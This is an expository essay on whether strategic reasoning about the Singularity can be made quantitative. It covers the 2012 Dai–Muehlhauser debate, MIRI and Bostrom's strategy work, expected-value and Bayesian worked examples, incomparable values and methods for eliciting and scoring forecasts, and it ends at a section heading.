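# Whether strategic reasoning about the Singularity can be made quantitative

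## The question and where it came from

The Singularity means the arrival of intelligence far above the human level, together with the rapid change many people expect to follow. In its best-known version, the "intelligence explosion", AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each advance speeds up the next. Anyone who takes this prospect seriously has to decide beforehand which technologies to hurry or delay, what research to fund, and how much to discuss in public. A strategic consideration is any fact, argument or value judgment that bears on such a decision. There are many, ranging from the price of computer chips to the moral claims of people who do not yet exist.

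People usually weigh these considerations by intuition. A quantitative strategy would give them numbers, combine the numbers by explicit rules, and compare the results for each course of action. In late August 2012, Wei Dai and Luke Muehlhauser argued in a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, over whether anybody could do this for the Singularity. Dai was a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, and Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute.

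The Singularity Institute was a small Californian nonprofit, founded in 2000, that wanted the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence to go well. In early 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its closest ally was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford where the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed work on threats to human survival.

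Four possibilities dominated the discussion. MIRI (2013) defined Friendly AI as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. Unfriendly AI is a superintelligent AI without such values, the outcome everyone in the debate wanted to avoid. Intelligence enhancement means raising human intellect, for instance by biological means, so that smarter people work on the problem. Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy as software. Work on one possibility could change the odds of the others. Some participants thought that open research on Friendly AI would also help careless builders, making unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before enhancement or emulation could help.

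### Probability, value and a common scale

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. One way to give the number a meaning is through bets: somebody whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.1 should think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

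EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a traveller has to catch a flight. A taxi to the airport costs $60 and takes 45 minutes, while the train costs $15 and takes 75 minutes. She estimates the chance of missing the flight at 2% by taxi and 10% by train, and a missed flight would cost her $300. She can't add dollars to minutes, so she makes them commensurable, or measurable on one scale, by valuing her time at $20 an hour. The expected cost is then 60 + 15 + 0.02 × 300 = $81 for the taxi and 15 + 25 + 0.10 × 300 = $70 for the train, so she should take the train.

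The margin is only $11 and depends on her own judgment. The taxi is the better choice if the true chance of missing the flight by train is above about 14%, or if she values her time at more than $42 an hour. She can estimate both figures fairly well, because she has made the journey before and knows what she earns. Someone choosing between Friendly AI research and whole brain emulation also needs a probability and a value, but has no past Singularities from which to estimate the probability and no obvious way to weigh, say, ten years of delay against a slightly smaller chance of extinction.

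### The exchange of August 2012

Muehlhauser had tried to encourage strategy work on LessWrong that spring. His *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) opened a series of posts with two lists, of thirteen and twelve questions. They included how hard Friendly AI is to create, how abruptly AI would take off, how to prevent an arms race, and how much a Friendly AI team must spend on security. He observed that nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works best, so the answers have to come from prediction.

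Some numerical estimates were already circulating. In the comments under that post, someone who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute said colleagues there had broken the danger into conditional steps: AI is possible this century, it then improves itself explosively, and the explosion ends in disaster. They gave the steps probabilities between 20% and 80%. He recalled that the product was between 10% and 20%, though he could not find the figures. People at the Singularity Institute thought the danger was much greater. For the speed of takeoff, the commenter advised scenario planning over probability estimates because there was so little useful data.

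In August, Dai opened by asking why neither the Singularity Institute nor LessWrong had attracted or produced any good strategists. Someone close to the institute had told him that several people there had worked on strategy but left only disorganised writings, which others had tried and failed to put in order. The general feeling, according to this person, was that the work was "bogged down or going in circles". Dai thought LessWrong was no better, because people there argued in various directions without much sense of progress.

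Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said there were notes and half-finished models, but the institute was short of time, money and people, and two of its most knowledgeable researchers had become unavailable, one of them to launch a separate organisation. He also said the basics had to come first, because few readers could follow a strategic argument when so many of its premises had never been clearly written up. Two large projects would supply those basics, he said, a monograph by Bostrom on superintelligence and the institute's own scholarly wiki on AI risk.

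Dai then asked how long the two institutes would need, if they did nothing else, to produce a document that argued for one specific strategy and took account of every important consideration already raised. If the answer was about two years, he would withdraw the charge. He would give very little weight to writings that only explained the considerations, with no prospect of forming an overall argument. Muehlhauser answered that the Oxford group planned to make policy recommendations around the time of Bostrom's book, and that a first full version of the wiki could be ready within two years, though he was not confident it would be.

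Dai then asked what procedure would turn all this material into recommendations. As far as he could tell, people could weigh the known considerations against each other only by intuition, which he thought was "especially unreliable" on this subject. He distrusted it partly because he had concluded, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), that he could not trust any critic of Friendly AI, including himself. He also did not think that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder and the main theorist of Friendly AI, or Yudkowsky's colleagues were much better at reaching the right conclusion by reasoning or intuition. If he was right, asking wiser people would not help, because the doubt applies to everyone with an opinion.

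Muehlhauser replied that the institute could certainly put the known arguments into a quantitative framework, and he had sketched a probability tree himself that April. But he worried that a tree full of made-up probabilities would not help much. He thought both institutes were still in "the qualitative stage that normally precedes quantitative analysis". No quantitative framework existed yet, but the book and the wiki would be rapid progress towards one. He named two sub-problems that could be formalized immediately. One was to build economic models of past jumps in "optimization power", roughly the capacity to steer events towards a goal, and see what they imply for an AI that improves itself. The other was to add AI data to Nagy's Performance Curve Database, which records how technologies improve over time, and derive forecasts for AI and brain emulation.

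Dai was not persuaded. He wrote that the considerations differ so much that at best they will need a variety of new methods, and at worst a large fraction may be impossible to quantify until the Singularity occurs. His example was the limit on how confident a small, secretive team could rationally be in its Friendly AI design. That problem might take a team several years, and a two-year programme would have to deal with many like it.

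In his last substantial answer, Muehlhauser changed the standard of success by saying that the recommendations would not be final. He suspected that in many or most cases they would favour policies that made progress in a direction that looked promising while also producing information about whether a nonprofit could build Friendly AI at all, how hard the problem is, what failure would look like, and how plausible the alternatives are. He added that people in other fields also make decisions under uncertainty and have tools for doing so. Still, he wrote, "Right now I expect to fail."

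This advice is sensible, but it only partly answers Dai's point, because deciding which information to seek is itself a problem of expected value. Suppose the traveller could learn for certain, before leaving home, whether the train would make her miss her flight. There is a one-in-ten chance that it would, in which case she would take the taxi, at an expected cost of $81. Otherwise she would take the train for $40. Her expected cost falls from $70 to 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 40, or about $44, so the knowledge is worth up to $26 to her. Every figure in that calculation comes from her original estimates, and without them she could not say whether the knowledge was worth a phone call or a day's work. Nobody needs the calculation when information is plainly important or takes very little effort to get, but research can take a team several years.

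Muehlhauser and Dai agreed on more than the thread might suggest. Neither thought a working method existed in 2012, and both distrusted invented numbers. They disagreed about the future, but neither gave much argument for his forecast. Muehlhauser's "normally" generalises from other fields, and he did not explain why strategy should develop as they did. Dai said only that a large fraction of the considerations *may* resist quantification. Later work can test both forecasts.

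Strategy had no agreed way to check an answer, so it was hard to tell quickly who was good at it. This difficulty came up in a side dispute about recruitment, when Dai suggested that the institute, which had mostly appealed for mathematicians, give more priority to finding strategists. Muehlhauser answered that mathematicians can show their usefulness quickly by commenting on a formal problem, but a would-be strategist has to read about 500 pages and spend months in conversation before anyone can judge their work. He said an appeal for strategists would bring in people who had thought about the subject for a month.

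### What became of the book and the wiki

Muehlhauser expected Bostrom's book in mid or late 2013. It came out in the summer of 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Muehlhauser's staff spent more than a hundred hours giving feedback on the drafts, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). The book did much of what he had hoped. It gathered arguments from scattered papers and posts into one ordered account, and a wave of interest in the long-term future of AI followed. But Bostrom still treated strategy qualitatively, setting out the considerations in prose. His main recommendations at the end included more strategic analysis and more people and institutions able to do it.

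The policy recommendations took longer. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, Bostrom, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn released the working paper *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* in December 2016. Desiderata are properties that a good policy should have. A list of them is still some way short of the argument for one strategy that Dai's 2012 test requires.

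The wiki that Muehlhauser proposed in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (May 2012) never appeared. The proposal listed more than a hundred articles, which selected authors would write at about the level of *Scientific American*. He roughly estimated the total cost at $462,000: $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers over two years, and $30,000 for design and hosting. He argued that a linear paper cannot answer every reader's objections, whereas linked articles would let readers go straight to the premises they doubted. Most of the articles would present research that existed only in private documents and in the heads of a few people.

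Dai had doubts from the start. He preferred that the institute write up its unpublished ideas as posts or papers and improve LessWrong's existing wiki. He had also noticed that Muehlhauser tended to explain the basics at length and trail off before "the good stuff", and he did not want the institute to do the same on a larger scale. Another commenter, who ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that it had not been a great success. The institute did take up Dai's suggestion to improve LessWrong's wiki. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012), posted in November, announced a large expansion of that wiki in preparation for the scholarly one.

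Five months later, MIRI changed its priorities. In its plan for 2013, it decided to invest little in expository research, its term for writing up clearly what experts already know, and the wiki would have been largely work of that kind. It planned to spend a minority of its research budget on strategic research itself. Very few people had the knowledge for strategic research, and newcomers could not easily catch up because so much of the existing analysis had never been written down. The work was also interdisciplinary and speculative, and it relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share. Mathematics was easier to start on. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

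A critic on LessWrong objected that the institute should not base even its own strategy on knowledge that existed only in two researchers' heads, because nobody outside could examine it. Muehlhauser said he had tried many ways to get the knowledge out of their heads, and that paying the two more would not make them write faster. Years later, a reader of the wiki proposal asked why nobody had carried it out, and said that research on AI risk was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate.

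The first of his two formal sub-problems fared better, and Yudkowsky's paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" took it up in 2013. But by February 2014, Muehlhauser had come to think that evidence on the large questions was very hard to get. In MIRI's review of the year, he wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get one "2:1 Bayesian update" on a strategically relevant variable, such as when AI will arrive or how fast it will take off. Such an update comes from evidence that is twice as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. It doubles the odds, raising a probability of 50% to about 67%, or 10% to about 18%.

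## Why the considerations have no common unit

Dai's claim that strategic considerations differ too much in nature for any known method is easiest to judge on a single decision. He had described one in a 2011 LessWrong post, where he asked whether people who wanted a good Singularity should try to build a Friendly AI directly, or should first help make humans more intelligent and leave the AI's design to them.

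### Friendly AI first or smarter people first

Dai assumed that humanity would want a friendly superintelligence sooner or later, because he did not expect present-day humans to remain the cleverest beings in the world. Enhancement might involve cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, drugs or surgery to help existing adults, or whole brain emulation to produce minds that engineers could improve as software. Meanwhile, supporters of enhancement would try to delay AI.

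He leaned towards enhancement, for reasons he could partly explain. Below some level of intelligence, nobody has a real chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem at best barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if building a Friendly one, which is harder, required only the same intelligence. He also expected the risk of an accident to rise and then fall with the builders' ability, presumably because weak builders produce nothing dangerous and very strong ones avoid mistakes. And he thought that if enhancement went wrong, the future was more likely to keep some human values.

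One reader pointed out that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a threshold makes sense only for a given period. Dai agreed and proposed a horizon of at most a hundred years, since enhancement or emulation would probably arrive within that time. Another reader asked why very intelligent people would work on safety when they might just as well speed up AI. Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly.

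An expected value calculation would need a number from each consideration:

| Consideration | Number it would have to supply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence that a Friendly AI design requires | Probability that people of present ability can produce one within the time available |
| Extra difficulty of Friendly over unfriendly AI | Probability that careless builders finish first |
| Accidents, leaks and rivalry | Amount by which a Friendly AI project raises the probability of unfriendly AI |
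| Speed of enhancement | Probability that enhanced researchers are ready before anyone builds AI |
| Motives of enhanced people | Probability that they work on safety and do not hasten AI |
| What a failed enhancement leaves behind | Value of a flawed but human future, compared with success and with extinction |

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, had already argued for the opposite order. He reasoned that engineers would probably need molecular nanotechnology to scan a brain neuron by neuron. By then they would have far more computing power than AI requires, and years of detailed pictures of working neural circuits, so somebody would build AI before anybody had upgraded a scanned human and kept that person sane. He compared the upgrade to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, which is harder than building the aircraft. As for biological enhancement, he feared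 that regulators would refuse experiments on humans, that even geniuses would need years to learn their field, and that minds pushed far beyond their natural design might go mad.

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if this forecast were wrong. If AI is far harder than enhancement, early work on Friendly AI does no harm, but if AI is easier, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. Delaying that work would therefore help in only a small range of cases, and in most others would make no difference or do harm.

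Dai answered with a case from the small range that he thought quite plausible, in which unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder. A Friendly AI project would then take resources away from enhancement and make it more likely that unfriendly AI comes first. Because a small range of cases can hold most of the probability, Yudkowsky's argument needs a probability for each case as well as a count. Neither man had a method for estimating these probabilities.

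Muehlhauser considered the same issues in 2013 and decided that the effect of powerful enhancement on science and the whole economy mattered most. He thought it would probably speed up both, and he reluctantly leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of Friendly AI. He was much less worried about Dai's threshold, because he thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they were not in a race.

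Yudkowsky has since moved towards enhancement. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, presents it as the most promising way forward once governments have shut down frontier AI development. The supplement still rejects enhancement as a way to win a race against AI companies, which was the 2008 objection, but a shutdown removes that objection by providing time for enhancement. The supplement also treats present-day researchers' belief that they have a solution as poor evidence that they have one.

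### What expected value supplies and what it needs

Someone trying to fill in the table could fail for three reasons. There may be no known way to convert one consideration into the terms of another, which is a gap in method. A conversion may exist, but without the data to set its weights, which is a gap in evidence. Or the outcomes may differ in value in ways that no amount of information would make comparable.

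In principle, expected value provides a way to compare considerations that have no common unit. An intelligence threshold and a leak of ideas both matter only through the probabilities of the same few outcomes, so we can compare how much each changes those probabilities. If a Friendly superintelligence has value 1 and extinction has value 0, we can value a flawed but human future by asking someone to compare it with a gamble that has probability p of Friendly AI and otherwise ends in extinction. If she is indifferent when p is 0.4, the flawed future has a value of 0.4.

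Now suppose, with invented figures, that a direct project has a 15% chance of success and otherwise ends in extinction. Enhanced researchers have a 30% chance of being ready before somebody builds an unfriendly AI. If they are ready, there is a 50% chance of Friendly AI, a 30% chance of the flawed human future and a 20% chance of extinction. Then:

EV(direct) = 0.15 × 1 = 0.15

EV(enhancement) = 0.30 × (0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.4) = 0.186

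Enhancement scores higher than the other strategy unless the chance of being ready in time is below about 24%. The two strategies score the same if the flawed future is worth no more than extinction. So one calculation can include considerations as different as the speed of embryo selection and the value of a flawed civilisation.

The sum requires a full list of outcomes, a probability for each outcome under each action, and a single scale of value. In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists when a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions. They must be complete, meaning that for any two gambles she prefers one or is indifferent. They must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They must be continuous, which guarantees that a figure like the 0.4 above exists, and independent, meaning that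 mixing both gambles with the same third one never changes their order. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected value, but she still has to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

Some of these considerations are unusually hard to find because they concern theory, not events. The difficulty of Friendly AI may already follow from facts about computation and human values whose implications nobody has worked out. Uncertainty about what follows from things already known is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory can't represent it. For example, someone who can't compute the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi might sensibly pay ten cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the digit is a 7. But the definition of pi fixes the digit, and the standard axioms give every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, so a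 credence of 0.1 violates them even though it is reasonable.

Dai named this as a central obstacle in 2011, together with philosophical uncertainty, where people often cannot agree even on what would count as a proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made progress on the mathematical part by publishing logical induction, an algorithm whose probabilities for unproved mathematical statements become coherent in the long run. It needs far too much computation for practical use. It also works on statements in a formal language, and nobody has formalized "people of present ability can design a Friendly AI". Dai suggested improving intuition by studying the history of AI and philosophy, or by practising against known biases. He doubted that this would be enough to reconcile people's very different intuitions, and how accurate such judgments can become is a separate, empirical question.

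### How confident a small team can be

In 2012, Dai told Muehlhauser that some quantities could take years to work out, and gave the limit on a small team's confidence in its own design as an example. The idea came from an earlier exchange with Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. Shulman expected a well-chosen team to adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe, so many projects that might have ended in disaster would be cancelled instead.

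Dai feared a different failure, in which the team proves its design safe but the proof is wrong or uses a wrong definition of safety. He said this still happens in cryptography, after decades of research into how to write such proofs. Somebody objected that proofs of an algorithm's correctness fail less often. Dai replied that people can test algorithms and easily define what a correct one does, and that Friendliness looked worse than security on both counts. A team working in secret and under time pressure also gives up most of its outside critics and doesn't have decades to learn from mistakes.

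Bayes' rule gives the limit a form. Let g be the probability, before any checks, that a candidate design is safe, and let f be the probability that an unsafe design passes every check the team can make. If safe designs always pass, the team's confidence in a design that has passed should be:

g / (g + (1 − g) × f)

If g is 10% and f is 20%, launching has a 36% chance of a good outcome. If f is only 1%, the chance is 92%. A team that could get a 50% chance by waiting should wait in the first case and launch in the second, so its strategy can depend on f.

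The formula is therefore available, but its inputs are hard to estimate. To estimate f from experience, the team would need to know how often comparable checks had let a dangerous design through, and nobody can safely release many superintelligences to find out. More of the same evidence would not help much either, because if the definition of safety is wrong, every check that relies on it will miss the error.

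Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Dai's comment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) but thought it understated the risks. The programmers might express their values correctly and then discover that the values were catastrophic, or the AI might have good values but a faulty model of the world. Even if the institute had a formal argument it considered airtight, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, Karnofsky would still put the probability of an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI above 90%. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He conceded that he had no tight argument for this, so the 90% is also an intuitive estimate.

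In 2013 Dai tried to infer the limit from a track record. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* observes that philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problems, while a Friendly AI design would make many philosophical assumptions, some of them permanent. On that record, a team could hardly be confident that all its assumptions were right. One commenter saw a selection effect, because solved problems usually leave philosophy and become sciences. Dai replied that most of those problems had solutions people could check by proof or experiment. Another participant rejected the comparison, saying that his methods were completely unlike those of philosophers who could not agree on free will. A third doubted that a good outcome required answers to these philosophical questions, because people might build an AI that leaves them in control and lets them keep thinking.

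Each of these views puts the team in a different reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a success rate), and each would set a different limit. The discussion produced no rule for choosing between them.

Dai also considered a reason to continue a Friendly AI project even if the best present estimate is that it increases the risk. Further investigation might overturn that estimate, he wrote in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, so it could be too early to decide. This is a fair argument for investigating, but the investigators will have to judge their own results, and there is also a limit to how confident they can be in that judgment.

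### Values that may be incomparable

Someone who knew the probability of every outcome would still have to compare how good the outcomes are. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives his arguments about one example, computer hardware. Faster progress in hardware would probably bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to make it safe. This looks bad on an impersonal view, which counts everybody who might ever live. A person-affecting view counts people who already exist, and it favours speed because advanced technology might save some who would otherwise die this century. No forecast can settle how much the lives of existing people count against those of possible future people.

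The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which no single unit can measure, from incomparable values, between which no comparison holds. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, most people would rank a great novel above a dull sonata without having a unit of artistic merit.

The main argument for something stronger is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and other philosophers have also used. Suppose superintelligence arrives thirty years later in a slow future than in a fast one. The risk of extinction is lower in the slow future, but many people now alive die without the benefits they would have received in the fast one. Suppose also that someone who knows all the facts thinks neither future is better. If the two were equally good, the slow future would become better than the fast one if its benefits arrived one day earlier at no extra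 risk. Many people would say that one day would not make it better. If they are right, the original futures were not equally good, and since neither was better, none of the three usual comparisons (better, worse or equal) holds.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". We could take a terrible version of the slow future, which everyone ranks below the fast one, and improve it in tiny steps until it became the original. She argues that it would be strange if one tiny step made two comparable things incomparable.

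Critics have attacked an earlier step of the argument, saying that one of the futures may be better and the person may be unable to tell which. Chang answers with cases where ignorance is hard to believe. For example, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better, and she still finds neither better when the coffee improves slightly. John Broome has proposed instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so whether one option is better than another sometimes has no definite answer.

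If Raz or Chang is right, preferences are not complete in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and no single number can represent the value of the slow future. Vagueness would also rule out a precise number, but if the person is only ignorant of the value, the number exists and they don't know it. The dispute matters only when a choice involves a trade-off, because a strategy that makes extinction less likely and also brings the benefits sooner is better on any of these views, without converting one consideration into the other. Even when there is a trade-off, ranges of value may rule out some options.

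### Arguments that reverse the conclusion

All this assumes that the important considerations are already on the table. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford, gave the name "crucial consideration" to one that would overturn the conclusion people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. He compared it to a hiker who has been carefully adjusting his course and then finds that the needle of his compass has come loose. A series of such considerations that point alternately in opposite directions is a "deliberation ladder". His main technological example, which draws partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, asks whether to give more money to nanotechnology:

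1. Nanotechnology promises better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, so fund it.
2. It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction, so do not fund it.
3. Somebody will develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. Fund it.
4. Responsible people already lead, so extra money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. Do not fund it.
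5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a massive project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer because it starts from a lower level of technology. An early start therefore gives more time for preparation, so push as hard as possible.
6. Superintelligence or universal surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would not reduce theirs. Humanity must face those dangers anyway, so oppose extra funding.
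7. Open opposition would antagonise scientists whose help is needed on more specific issues, where success is likelier. Do not oppose it.

Bostrom's slides leave the eighth step blank, and he saw no reason to think that the reversals would stop there. Each step has a direction but no magnitude. If the steps had magnitudes, a new one would change the recommendation only when it outweighed the sum of everything before it. Some pairs of steps have a common unit that is easy to find. Steps 4 and 5 differ on whether extra funding shortens or lengthens the time for preparation, which an estimate in years would settle. Comparing steps 6 and 7 means weighing the order in which technologies arrive against the goodwill of scientists. The only common measure for these is their effect on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate.

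Bostrom thought ladders especially likely for utilitarians who take the whole future into account. Billions of people have tried to live well by ordinary standards and learned from the results, but nobody has experience of what matters over billions of years. The utilitarian goal is also hard to understand, for instance if the universe is infinite. He added that humanity may be close enough to a turning point to see its outline but not what to do about it, and that thinkers may have only recently found the tools for discovering such arguments.

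Candidate considerations can come from unexpected subjects. *Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's reply to Bostrom on hardware, which starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations among some 10²² stars. At least one step between a star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not an unfriendly superintelligence, because one that colonised the universe would be visible too. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, and waiting longer for AI would look less safe.

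Dai added another consideration in 2025. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that work on safety problems leaders already understand may have low or even negative expected value, because it brings forward the deployment of powerful AI and leaves less time for problems they do not see. In a comment under the post, he noted that nobody had written down such a short argument in two or three decades of discussion, took this as a sign of how bad people are at strategic thinking, and asked what else was missing.

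Bostrom offered partial remedies. He advised against hasty and irreversible action, and he wanted more analysis and a civilisation better able to deliberate. He also suggested that a striking new argument should change expected values by less than it seems to. Suppose an argument turns the estimated value of a project from +10 to −10, and there is a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the original figure. The estimate should then move only to 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2. For conflicts between moral theories he proposed an imaginary parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. Bargaining doesn't require a common unit of value, but it does require probabilities for the theories and rules for the delegates.

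His most systematic proposal borrows from chess programs, which cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. They look perhaps a dozen half-moves ahead and then score the position with a simple evaluation function:

Eval = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × centre control + …

The weights c₁, c₂ and so on are exchange rates. If a pawn counts for 1 point and each extra available move for 0.1, ten extra moves make up for a lost pawn. Bostrom wanted a similar function for what he calls maxipok, the aim of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (the extinction of humanity, or the permanent loss of most of its potential). That probability is a common unit, but few people can say how a particular grant or law affects it.

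Bostrom therefore looked for signposts, quantities that people can recognise from a distance and have good reason to want more or less of. "Maximise expected value" is not a useful signpost because it gives little help with a specific decision. In his tentative list, Bostrom favoured biological cognitive enhancement, research on controlling AI, international cooperation and a long lead for the frontrunner in AI. He opposed faster progress in hardware, AI and nanotechnology and, with less confidence, in brain emulation and synthetic biology. Dai's enhancement route therefore includes both biological enhancement, which Bostrom wanted to be faster, and emulation, which he thought should probably be slower. Bostrom put only a question mark beside economic growth, which Muehlhauser thought was the dominant factor.

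An evaluation function would put all these considerations on one scale, but only for someone who already had the weights. Chess players can find the weights because masters have seen many thousands of games end and computers can play many more, so they can detect a bad weight from lost games. Strategists thinking about superintelligence have no completed cases to learn from. Bostrom wrote his function as f(wisdom, coordination, differential technological development, …), where the last term means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He gave no weights and did not say how the terms combine. The difficulty Dai described remains in choosing the weights, though this involves fewer and more definite questions than before.

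The signs alone are enough for some choices. If an action advances research on control and affects nothing else on the list, it is an improvement whatever the weights are. But synthetic biology might both create new risks to human survival and help produce more intelligent people, which Bostrom wanted to happen sooner. He called this a difficult trade-off and guessed that the technology was bad on balance, though he said he had not thought about it as carefully as the others.

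## Turning intuitions into probabilities

The comparison between a direct Friendly AI project and enhancement used a 30% chance that enhanced researchers would be ready in time. No dataset contains a figure like that, so it has to come from someone's judgment. Decision analysts have methods for eliciting such numbers and scoring them afterwards, and researchers have now used these methods on several hundred forecasters of AI. Dai thought intuition was especially unreliable on this subject, and the results partly support him.

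### How a belief becomes a number

One method compares an uncertain event with a gamble of known odds. An interviewer offers someone a choice between $100 if a certain law passes by June and $100 if a wheel stops on red, where red covers 20% of the wheel. If she prefers to bet on the law, the interviewer enlarges the red area until she no longer cares which bet she gets. If red then covers 35% of the wheel, her credence that the law will pass by June is 35%. The prize is the same in both bets, so her attitude to risk doesn't distort the answer.

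Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan found a partial solution in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by 2030. But doubling money in 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, so a person's willingness to take such a bet depends on how much she wants cash now as well as on how likely she thinks disaster is.

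For a quantity such as the year a technology will arrive, the interviewer asks the expert for a range. The expert might first name the year by which she sees a 5% chance of arrival, then the year by which she sees a 95% chance, and then the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Most people make their ranges too narrow. In a classic experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it about 40% of the time.

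The wording of a question can also change what the resulting number means. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that these are different quantities. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of her fellow panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

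Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule grades the forecast. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common rule in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but reports f can expect a score of

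p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects 0.21, but if she exaggerates to 100% she expects 0.30. The logarithmic score, another common rule, is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. It has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

A good score requires two different abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people forecast rain for 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them:

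| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every day | 50 of 100 days | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on 50 days, 20% on the other 50 | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the rest | 0.16 |
| Cath | 60% on 50 days, 40% on the other 50 | All of the first 50, none of the rest | 0.16 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Ben is also calibrated, and he can partly tell wet days from dry ones. Cath tells them apart perfectly, but her probabilities are far too close to 50%. Her score equals Ben's, yet anyone who had seen her record could read her 60% as 100% and her 40% as 0% and never be wrong. So a strategist with good discrimination and poor calibration would still be valuable if there were a record to use in correcting her forecasts.

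### When to trust an expert's intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper on when expert intuition can be trusted. Kahneman was famous for documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. They warned that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that these conditions hold.

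Both conditions hold for nurses who can tell that a premature baby is developing an infection before blood tests show it. People who pick individual shares mostly fail the first. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor was remarkably accurate at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients.

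Judgments about the Singularity as a whole fail the feedback condition, because no strategy for it has yet succeeded or failed. Regularity is harder to assess. Some parts of the subject, such as the growth of computing power, are fairly regular, and people who forecast them get feedback within months. Other parts may follow no pattern that anyone can observe beforehand, such as whether a safety method that works on present systems will work on much more capable ones.

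Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and can't sense which are which. A person who has correctly predicted AI test results for several years has earned some trust in her predictions for the next year. She may feel just as sure about how abruptly AI will take off, but she has had no practice at predicting that.

### The record of human forecasters

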